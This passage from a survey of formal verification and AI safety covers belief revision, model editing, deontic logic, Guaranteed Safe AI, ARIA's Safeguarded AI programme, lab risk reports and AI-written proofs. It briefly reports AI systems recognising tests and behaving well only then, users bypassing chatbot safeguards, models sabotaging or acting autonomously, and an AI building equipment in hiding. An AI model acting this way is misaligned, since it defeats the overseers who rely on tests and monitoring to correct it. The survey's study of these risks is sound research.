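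A sufficient reason for a large language model's output has to hold whatever words replace the rest of the prompt, including "ignore the above", so the only sufficient reason may be nearly the whole prompt. Allowing only sensible replacements could avoid this, but someone would have to define "sensible". Knowledge representation researchers still work on this kind of explanation. Marques-Silva (2026) presented *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* at the KR conference in July 2026.

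### Changing one belief and keeping the rest in order

An explanation may reveal that a system relies on a false belief, which someone then has to correct. Belief revision is the theory of how to make such corrections consistently. It began in philosophy with Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM approach its name. Most of the research now comes from knowledge representation.

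Suppose an agent believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that Rome is in Italy, and that nothing is in two cities at once. It then learns that the tower has moved to Rome. If it adds this to its existing beliefs, they contradict one another. It could give up the belief about Paris, or keep that belief and decide that some things are in two cities. Both repairs are consistent, so logic alone does not determine which one to make. The AGM approach adds a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. If the rule about cities ranks above the belief about Paris, the agent gives up the belief about Paris and concludes that the tower is in Italy.

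The theory also sets general requirements that any reasonable revision should meet. A theorem shows that a method of revision meets them if and only if some such ranking could produce it.

Language models made the problem practical. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues made a small change to the weights of one layer in a language model, after which it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers call this model editing. The usual tests of an edit correspond loosely to demands from belief revision:

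| Demand on a revision | Test of an edited model |
|---|---|
| Accept the new belief | Does the model now place the tower in Rome? |
| Treat equivalent wordings alike | Does it do so when the question is reworded? |
| Give up no more than necessary | Does it still place other landmarks correctly? |
| Accept the consequences and stay consistent | Does it now say that the tower is in Italy? |

The early tests concentrated on the first three rows. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested the consequences of about 5,000 edits. The leading editing methods failed to make consistent changes to the models' knowledge. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

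In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues explicitly described model editing as essentially a belief revision problem and listed 12 open problems with it. One is that a language model may have no beliefs of its own to revise, because it can imitate many speakers who disagree. They also built a partly artificial collection of facts, for which they could calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe after each edit, and found that an edited language model fell short of that standard. Although they credited belief revision research for the problem, their ideal reasoner followed probability theory rather than the AGM demands. Probability suits language models because they give graded answers, whereas an AGM agent either believes something or does not.

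The older theory may be more useful for forgetting. It distinguishes revision from contraction, in which an agent stops believing something without believing the opposite. Developers want something similar when they try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for poison, from a model. In the theory, an agent cannot give up a conclusion while keeping all the premises that imply it. Similarly, a model that has lost the recipe but retains the chemistry behind it may still be able to derive it, and removing enough chemistry to prevent this may also remove knowledge that honest users need. Testing for the recipe alone is therefore not enough, though the theory does not determine which premises to give up.

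Researchers in the field were poorly placed to follow this up. Delgrande and colleagues admit that work on belief revision has been almost entirely theoretical, that its few implementations do not scale well, and that it lacks compelling examples and benchmarks. Even the builders of large knowledge graphs, which are explicit collections of facts, tend not to treat updates as belief revision. Model editing could supply the missing examples and benchmarks, but a theory about lists of sentences does not specify which weights to change.

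### What should an agent do after breaking a rule?

Rules of conduct raise another problem of consistency, because a good code also covers what to do when someone has broken it. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has struggled with such duties for decades. The puzzle about the surgeon that Bringsjord and colleagues discussed is one example, and a puzzle that the philosopher James Forrester published in 1984 is even simpler. In Forrester's version, a man must not commit murder, but if he does, he must do it gently. An office version for a software agent runs as follows:

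1. The agent ought not to send customer records outside the company.
2. If it sends them, it ought to send them encrypted.
3. It sends them.

The second and third statements imply that the agent ought to send the records encrypted. In standard deontic logic, if an agent ought to do A, and A is impossible without B, then it ought to do B. Sending the records encrypted is impossible without sending them, so the agent ought to send the records, which contradicts the first rule. Yet the two rules make sense together, and many security policies contain similar rules.

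The standard logic goes wrong because it considers only the best possible situations, and in those the agent sends nothing. A common remedy is to rank all the outcomes:

- best: the agent does not send the records
- worse: it sends them encrypted
- worst: it sends them unencrypted.

A duty that depends on a condition then concerns the best outcomes in which the condition is true. Overall, the agent ought not to send the records. Among the outcomes in which it does send them, the best are those in which it encrypts them, so if it breaches the first duty, it ought to encrypt. The second duty no longer cancels the first. But the agent also has to know which duty applies now. If it can still stop the transfer, it should. If the records have already gone, it is too late to stop or encrypt them, and the code needs a further rule, perhaps to report the breach.

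Delgrande and colleagues credit knowledge representation with much of the recent progress in deontic reasoning. They mention work on building ethical principles into a planner and on groups of agents that follow norms. Language model developers face a related task when they write rules for their models' conduct. The best-known examples, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, are written in ordinary English, not a formal logic. OpenAI's document ranks instructions by authority and lets users override some defaults. Logicians have studied both priorities and defaults for decades, but lawyers and managers use them too, so the resemblance does not show that anyone borrowed from logic. The published documents also cannot show which tools a company uses internally.

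A deontic logic could be more useful to the people who write a language model's rules than to the model itself. The model does not derive its behaviour from the rules by proof, so two contradictory rules would not lead it to conclude that everything is permitted. It would more likely follow one rule in some conversations and the other in the rest. The rule writers could translate the most important rules into the logic and have a program look for conflicts and for breaches that no rule covers, much as the ONCOCIN checker looked for gaps in the rules for chemotherapy. This is feasible for rules about actions that a program can identify, such as sending a file. Translating a rule against "harmful" advice would leave "harmful" undefined.

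### Rules that a network's output must obey

Some rules are precise enough to impose on a network directly. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a network with explicit logic, and in a few of them the logic guarantees a property of the result. In 2022 Eleonora Giunchiglia and colleagues added 243 logical requirements to a collection of road videos, such as that a traffic light cannot be both red and green. They tested six leading networks that had learned from the videos alone, and the networks' predictions violated the requirements more than 90% of the time. Using the requirements to train the networks and correct their output guaranteed that the predictions met every requirement, and could also make them more accurate.

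That guarantee is much easier to obtain than a proof about the whole network, but it only ensures that the labels are consistent with one another. A system that reports a green light when the light is red still satisfies the rule about traffic lights. The correction acts on the network's output, as a shield does, but a shield also uses a model of what may happen next.

A more ambitious aim is to prove that a machine with a network inside it behaves safely. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives the example of a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Let p be the distance between them, v their relative speed, and B a fixed braking strength. A network f chooses the acceleration, and the condition to prove is

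if p > v²/(2B), then f(p, v) ≤ −B.

In words, if there is still enough room to brake, the network must brake at least that hard. The whole proof has three parts:

1. A network verifier proves that the network meets the condition for the numbers it actually receives, which engineers have rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.
2. A further proof connects those numbers with real distances and speeds.
3. A theorem prover shows that any controller that meets the condition avoids a collision.

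The third part does not depend on the details of the network, so engineers could retrain the network and repeat only the first part. The example is useless as a controller because its condition requires the network to brake even when the other car is a kilometre ahead. Komendantskaya presents it as a toy example in which the network imitates a controller that always brakes. A practical condition would allow the car to accelerate when it has enough room, as Fulton and Platzer's does.

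Connecting the parts is also hard because each tool has its own language. The language Vehicle lets an engineer state the property once and translates it for the other tools. In 2025 it worked with one network verifier, Marabou, and one proof assistant, Agda. Komendantskaya wants it to support provers that are better at differential equations, which describe how cars move.

Vehicle can also turn a property into a training objective, so that the network learns to satisfy it before anyone attempts a proof. This requires a logic whose statements have degrees of truth, because training works by small improvements. Properties such as robustness concern all inputs in a region, so the logic must handle "for every" as well as "and" and "or". According to Komendantskaya, only one of the established fuzzy logics remains sound and complete when extended in this way, and it has sudden jumps that make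 it unsuitable for training. A newer proposal replaces "for every" with a type of average, but nobody has yet shown that the resulting logic is sound and complete.

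## Proposals for AI with proved guarantees, 2016 to 2026

To prove that a car avoids collisions, engineers have to describe the road and the other drivers as well as the neural network that steers. In 2016 Seshia and colleagues named five challenges to proving such things about machines with learned parts, a goal they called verified AI, and proposed one principle for meeting each challenge. By 2022, when their article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, they had three principles for each challenge and had implemented some of these principles in software.

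Their main example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera films the road, a network recognises obstacles, and a controller applies the brakes.

| Challenge | Difficulty in the example | One of the proposed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model the environment | Nobody can list every road user and what each might do | Work out which assumptions the proof needs, and have the car monitor them as it drives |
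| Write the specification | "Recognises pedestrians" has no formal definition | Specify the distance the whole car must keep, and derive from it what the network must get right |
| Model the learned part | One camera image contains 600,000 pixels | Vary meaningful features, such as the time of day or the colour of a car, instead of pixels |
| Compute the answer | No algorithm can settle every question about a system that mixes software and motion | Measure how close each simulated drive comes to breaking the rule, and search for the worst |
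| Design for correctness from the start | Training does not begin with a specification | Add a simple, verified backup that takes over from the network |

The environment is particularly hard to model. If a model of the traffic around a self-driving car allows other cars to do anything they physically could, an accident is always possible and the verifier rejects every design. If the model assigns probabilities to their behavior, someone has to justify those probabilities. Seshia and colleagues recommend using probabilities where there is good evidence for them and assuming the worst case elsewhere.

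In 2020 Daniel Fremont, Seshia and others used two tools, Scenic and VerifAI, to test an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The system uses a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position from camera images. The team described the possible conditions in Scenic, a language for generating random scenes, and VerifAI searched a flight simulator for conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the centreline. It found many, and in some the aircraft left the runway. The team traced the failures to their causes, confirmed these with further tests, and retrained the network. Several types of failure then disappeared, and the aircraft followed the line better.

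This was useful engineering but not a proof. Seshia and colleagues count it as formal methods because the search starts from a formal specification. They acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet built a deep reinforcement learning system that was provably safe all the way from its sensors to its actions.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

A more radical proposal drew on an idea from the 1990s. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University wanted computers to run programs from strangers safely. In their method, proof-carrying code, the receiver publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read. Then:

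1. The sender supplies a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
2. The receiver's computer works out, from the program itself, what such a proof has to establish.
3. It checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof establishes exactly that.

Suppose the program is allowed to read a list of ten numbers, at positions 0 to 9. For every instruction that reads position i, the receiver requires a proof that i is between 0 and 9. The proof is easy if the program tests i just before reading. If someone removes the test before the program arrives, the proof no longer matches the program, and the receiver rejects the program. The receiver does not need to trust the sender, because a false proof fails the check.

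In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves only through proved guarantees. They adopted proof-carrying code under its original name, a clear case of absorption. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People could therefore use designs from an AI they do not trust, and no amount of intelligence would help the AI prove something false.

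They also wanted proofs about hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof and a way to reveal tampering, and engineers would combine them into larger systems. Ordinary verified software would replace neural networks where possible. The near-term examples they gave included AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

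A rule about reading memory concerns only the program and the computer, but a rule against hurting people also requires a description of how the program's actions affect the world.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combined these proposals into one framework. Its 17 authors came from all three communities and included Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia, Wing, Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They also included Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, and Joseph Halpern, known in knowledge representation for his work on reasoning about knowledge and causes.

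They argue against relying on tests because a test covers only the conditions in which someone runs it. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges built in the 1870s, before engineers had a deeper theory. About a quarter of those bridges collapsed within the decade.

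Under their definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings and covers every future effect relevant to safety
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate
- a verifier, which establishes how far the system meets the specification according to the world model.

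The guarantee may be a proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Each part has its own scale, ranked by how much safety an approach would bring if it succeeded:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
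| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, compared with models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few simpler properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
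| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which networks supply the meaning of some terms | Automated attacks based on the system's answers |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
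| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. But a high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator mostly guarantees good behaviour in the simulator.

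### An island's power supply

Advocates of this approach often mention the task of balancing an electricity grid. In a small invented case, an AI manages the power for an island with wind turbines, a battery and a diesel generator. Fuel is expensive, so the AI tries to leave the generator off.

According to the world model, the island never uses more than 6 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour, and the wind may supply nothing. The generator takes an hour to start and can then meet all demand by itself. The specification is

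G(supply ≥ demand).

Every hour, the AI proposes to start the generator or to leave it off. Leaving it off may drain 6 MWh from the battery. If the AI then orders a start, the generator takes another hour to start, which may drain another 6 MWh. The verifier therefore accepts "leave it off" only if the battery holds at least 12 MWh, and otherwise a simple program starts the generator. As with a shield, the proof holds whatever the AI chooses. On the scales above, the verifier would be level 9, the specification level 3, and the world model level 3 if experts had audited it.

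The world model fails if a cold spell raises demand to 7 MWh. Two hours without wind then take 14 MWh from a battery that may hold only 12, and the lights go out although the theorem is still true. Engineers can allow for such errors. By a formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least

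(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the model's chance of error is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the guarantee for a year of 8,760 hours is about 92%, which leaves up to an 8% chance of a blackout.

The specification fails if "demand" means the power that connected customers use, because the AI can satisfy the specification by disconnecting a village. A rule against disconnecting anyone would prevent this, but it would also stop the AI from cutting off a swimming pool to keep the hospital running in an emergency.

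The verifier could contain a mistake, or the engineers could install a different version of the program from the one they checked. Even a sound verifier would be useless if it returned "unknown" for most proposals, because the generator would run all day and the island would have no reason to pay for the AI.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Managing an island's electricity is simple compared with most of what people want AI to do. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that formal verification fails outside such settings because its guarantees depend on complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology are far from having. Even with complete rules, Dickson added, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Engineers had known this for decades, so it was puzzling that leading advocates of verification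 mostly dismissed it.

Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's article that physicists do have complete laws for everyday life in the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Other readers argued about this at length. One objected that nobody could predict from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers fill such gaps with measurements. Another defended Omohundro's physics but probably agreed with the doubts about verification.

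The argument about fundamental laws settles little, because Dickson's point about data holds even if Omohundro is right. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this point in a footnote, where they say that no one could work out from perfect knowledge of physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

They have three replies to the general objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works if the uncertainty is estimated honestly, but the guarantee may then be too weak to be useful.

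They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI's own model may also be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and very accurate. They suggest having the model allow people to do anything within certain limits, and requiring the proof to cover everything they might do. But this is why the verifier for a self-driving car rejected every design, and limits narrow enough to avoid that result are again assumptions about how people behave.

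Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so engineers can argue about them and monitor them. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the car checks the assumptions as it drives and switches to a backup with a smaller set of safety rules when they fail. This helps if there is time to react. The island example allows an hour, but Fulton and Platzer's car on the wet road may detect the failed assumption too late to stop.

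Biology is the hardest case. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic compared what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This objection defeats any promise to prove that a new piece of DNA is harmless. It does not apply to Tegmark and Omohundro's synthesiser if "certain pathogens" means a fixed list, because a machine can check an order against a list without a model of the human body, though it would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

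### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they cannot say how to formalise "never give harmful advice". Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the recipient. A specification could instead forbid advice the AI believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a way to read beliefs from a network. Simpler substitutes for harm are also risky, because a capable system may find actions that satisfy the substitute and still hurt someone.

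A reader of Dickson's article who supports proof-carrying code showed that the problem exists even between computers. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof concerns only that program. But the program might also send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might ever contact, including their undiscovered bugs.

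Omohundro replied that his aim was to protect infrastructure from AI, so engineers would prove that the database has no such bug. This is a good answer, because the owner of a database can specify what should never happen to it, but it is a much smaller claim than a proof that an AI is safe. When the discussion turned to an AI that builds its own equipment in hiding, outside all verified infrastructure, Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge. The remedy he had in mind required all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, which is more a political condition than a technical one.

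Another common defence, only partly true, is that the difficulty isn't special to this approach because nearly every approach to AI safety needs a formal objective. Developers who train a model on human judgements need people who can recognise harm, which is easier than defining it. They can therefore proceed without a formal definition of harm, though they get no guarantee.

Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* goes further, arguing that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone is a weak reason to give up on verification, since verifying a ReLU network is also NP-complete and tools still do it for many networks.

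The objections therefore apply to guarantees for general-purpose AI operating among people, but not to guarantees for systems with a clear boundary and a short list of things that must not happen. Most proponents would agree that the objections fail for these narrower systems. Whether the narrower guarantees would reduce the larger risk depends on how people deploy AI, which a British programme set out to influence.

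### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI's decisions reach a power grid or a clinical trial only with a proof that they were safe enough. Ammann (2026) recalls in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that successful demonstrations were supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

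| Part | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and software to check them | Expanded, with £18 million moved from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop AI for the gatekeeper | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy, clinical trials, telecommunications and similar fields | First projects continued, second round cancelled, and money redirected to cybersecurity |

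ARIA funded 22 projects in the theory part alone, according to its *Funded projects*. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics, to seek one language for describing many types of model. Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey received funding to develop a logic as a basis for verified machine learning, a problem that her work on Vehicle had left open. By April 2025 ARIA was also funding nine application teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

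Then general-purpose AI improved faster than the programme's designers had expected. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that a special team to develop the machine learning had become much less valuable, because ordinary models would soon have many of the same abilities. He thought he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant for the £18 million. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before the deadline.

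The change to the applications was a bigger retreat. A gatekeeper reduces risk only if people cannot get the same dangerous abilities without it. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, concedes that events have disproved the hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents write verified software and hardware designs.

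The effort required had always been the main barrier to such software. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications, Ammann recalls that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. AI is making proofs far less laborious, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call, teams were to work in eight-week sprints, with independent attackers testing the results of each one. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a further round offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and had a deadline of 31 October 2026.

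These projects are too new to judge. From the earlier phase, ARIA highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people working in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and was still developing products with industrial partners. The theory projects were meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages, and ARIA lists at least six of these projects as closed. So the programme has produced foundations and tools that are still in development, but it stopped trying to make gatekeepers the normal way to deploy powerful AI before anyone could find out whether they would work.

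The new direction is close to what one critic, Hatfield-Dodds, had recommended. Hatfield-Dodds supported using AI to write verified software but denied that this could replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ammann's plan also leaves that work to others, and lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### What laboratories rely on in 2026

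AI companies mostly defend the safety of their models with written arguments based on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power have long required safety cases. A safety case may include proofs, but it can also rest on tests, expert judgement and experience.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. One commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, said the report was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

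Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) develops the argument at much greater length. Its section on misalignment contains eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in some situations. Another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This corresponds to the requirement in Guaranteed Safe AI that the world model cover every relevant effect, and nobody knows how to prove that either condition holds.

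The evidence for most of these claims is at the lower levels of the verifier scale. Anthropic lists weaknesses that Dalrymple and colleagues would recognise, including that models may notice more often than the company believes that they are being tested.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than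 the public evidence suggested. An argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, but a proof about a sandbox, if its assumptions hold, does not depend on how capable the program inside it is.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but required no redactions. METR had more access when it reviewed another section, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR had already found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion on that subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

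Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. With proof-carrying code, the receiver can check everything without trusting the sender. Ammann's programme includes research on proofs that outsiders could check without seeing confidential information. This would help only with claims that someone can state formally, such as "a program in this sandbox cannot write to files outside it", and not with "severe misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic's argument already relies on sandboxes.

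## Formal proofs written by language models, 2023 to 2026

ARIA's revised plan depends on AI making proofs much less laborious to produce. The labor they required had long kept them out of almost all software. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 kernel, reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, fewer than the 27 that Ammann gives. The kernel has about 9,000 lines of code, or about 450 per person-year. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that much of the expert work went into the specification, which was needed for the proofs to mean anything.

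Proofs also tend to be longer than the programs they verify. VentureBeat puts the usual ratio at eight lines of proof for each line of code, and says that only fields such as avionics, nuclear reactor control and cryptography could justify the expense. A change to the program may also invalidate the proof, as *ProofCoder* (2026) points out. Formalization was also slow in mathematics. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that it took a working week to put one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form that a proof assistant could check.

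### How a model and a proof assistant work together

A language model can do most of this writing, and nobody has to trust it:

1. A person or a model writes the statement to be proved in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq.
2. The model writes a proof.
3. The assistant's kernel, a small program that does nothing but check proofs, goes through every step. If a step fails, the assistant reports the error and what remains to be proved.
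4. The model revises the proof and tries again, until the kernel accepts it or the time runs out.

As with proof-carrying code, people need to trust only the checker, so they can accept a proof that passes even if the model guessed or reasoned badly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that developers keep the checker small so that others can audit it.

When a proof checker accepts a model's proof, the question is settled, but a model that gives up may have missed a proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, show that no improvement in the model can completely remove this asymmetry. In logic, a Σ₁ statement is a claim that at least one case passes a mechanical check, so a single example proves it. "Some input crashes this program" is a Σ₁ statement. A Π₁ statement is a claim that every case passes, so no list of examples can prove it. "This program never crashes"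 is a Π₁ statement, and a million successful runs do not prove it. But "there is a proof that this program never crashes" is a Σ₁ statement, so the model can search for a single finite proof.

In 2023 Emily First and colleagues built Baldur, a system in which a language model wrote whole proofs and repaired failed ones using their error messages. Together with an earlier tool, it proved 65.7% of 6,336 theorems from a library for the proof assistant Isabelle. In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's programming agent could complete many complex steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. In February 2026 Theorem, a verification start-up, used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean. People spent about two days on the translation, which the company estimates would have taken one person 2.75 years by hand.

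A closer comparison with seL4 came in September 2026, when *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) described a proof about the whole of xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. Unlike seL4's developers, xv6's developers had not designed it with verification in mind. The researchers planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, which is 30 times the ratio that VentureBeat gives, though length matters much less when nobody has to write the proof by hand.

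### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem published a much larger project on 22 October 2026. It covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library has small test programs that pass an input to part of its code, and Anthropic's model Claude turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

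Suppose a program reads a number n from a file and copies n bytes into a space that holds 100. A fuzzer finds the bug only if it generates a file with a large enough n. A proof must show that n is at most 100 whenever the program reaches the copying step. If the program never tests n, the proof fails at that step, and a file with n = 101 is a counterexample.

Attempts of this kind exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, from the Russian news site OpenNET, 2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof.

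The proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But they cover only code compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. The same library compiled for an ordinary desktop computer consists of different instructions, which the proofs don't cover. That limit may not last, since eight days later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the more complicated type of processor found in most desktop computers and servers. The RISC-V proofs also leave out problems that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads other libraries while running, or when the hardware misbehaves.

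The project could cover so many libraries partly because it needed so little specification. The requirement not to crash applies to every program, and the existing tests already showed where to apply it. A decompression library could meet this requirement and still produce the wrong output for every file. In two smaller parts of the project, Claude proved stronger properties. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard version. The team still compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95%, and the remaining differences, fewer than a thousand, were edge cases the team already knew about.

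Some of the authors had earlier worked on proofs about neural networks. Jason Gross, who founded Theorem, and Rajashree Agrawal had led the work on compact proofs about small transformers. Nicholas Carlini had worked with Guy Katz and Clark Barrett in 2017, using Reluplex to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network mislabel it.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The change in scale was even clearer in mathematics, where people had already stated most of the problems precisely. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a Lean version of its newly announced proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI formalised the 166-page paper in 17 hours. Cook estimates that doing this by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook. At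 the textbook rate, it would have taken 6,640 hours.

In the same week, DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, announced that Claude had produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days to produce. It has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematics library, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded once they used Prove2Me, a Columbia platform that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which.

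In October OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published more than 700 of the resulting manuscripts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, counts 290 results with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none had a Lean version. But for about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed that it did.

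### A correct proof of the wrong statement

*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains that a kernel certifies only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, with every term taken as formally defined. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what someone meant.

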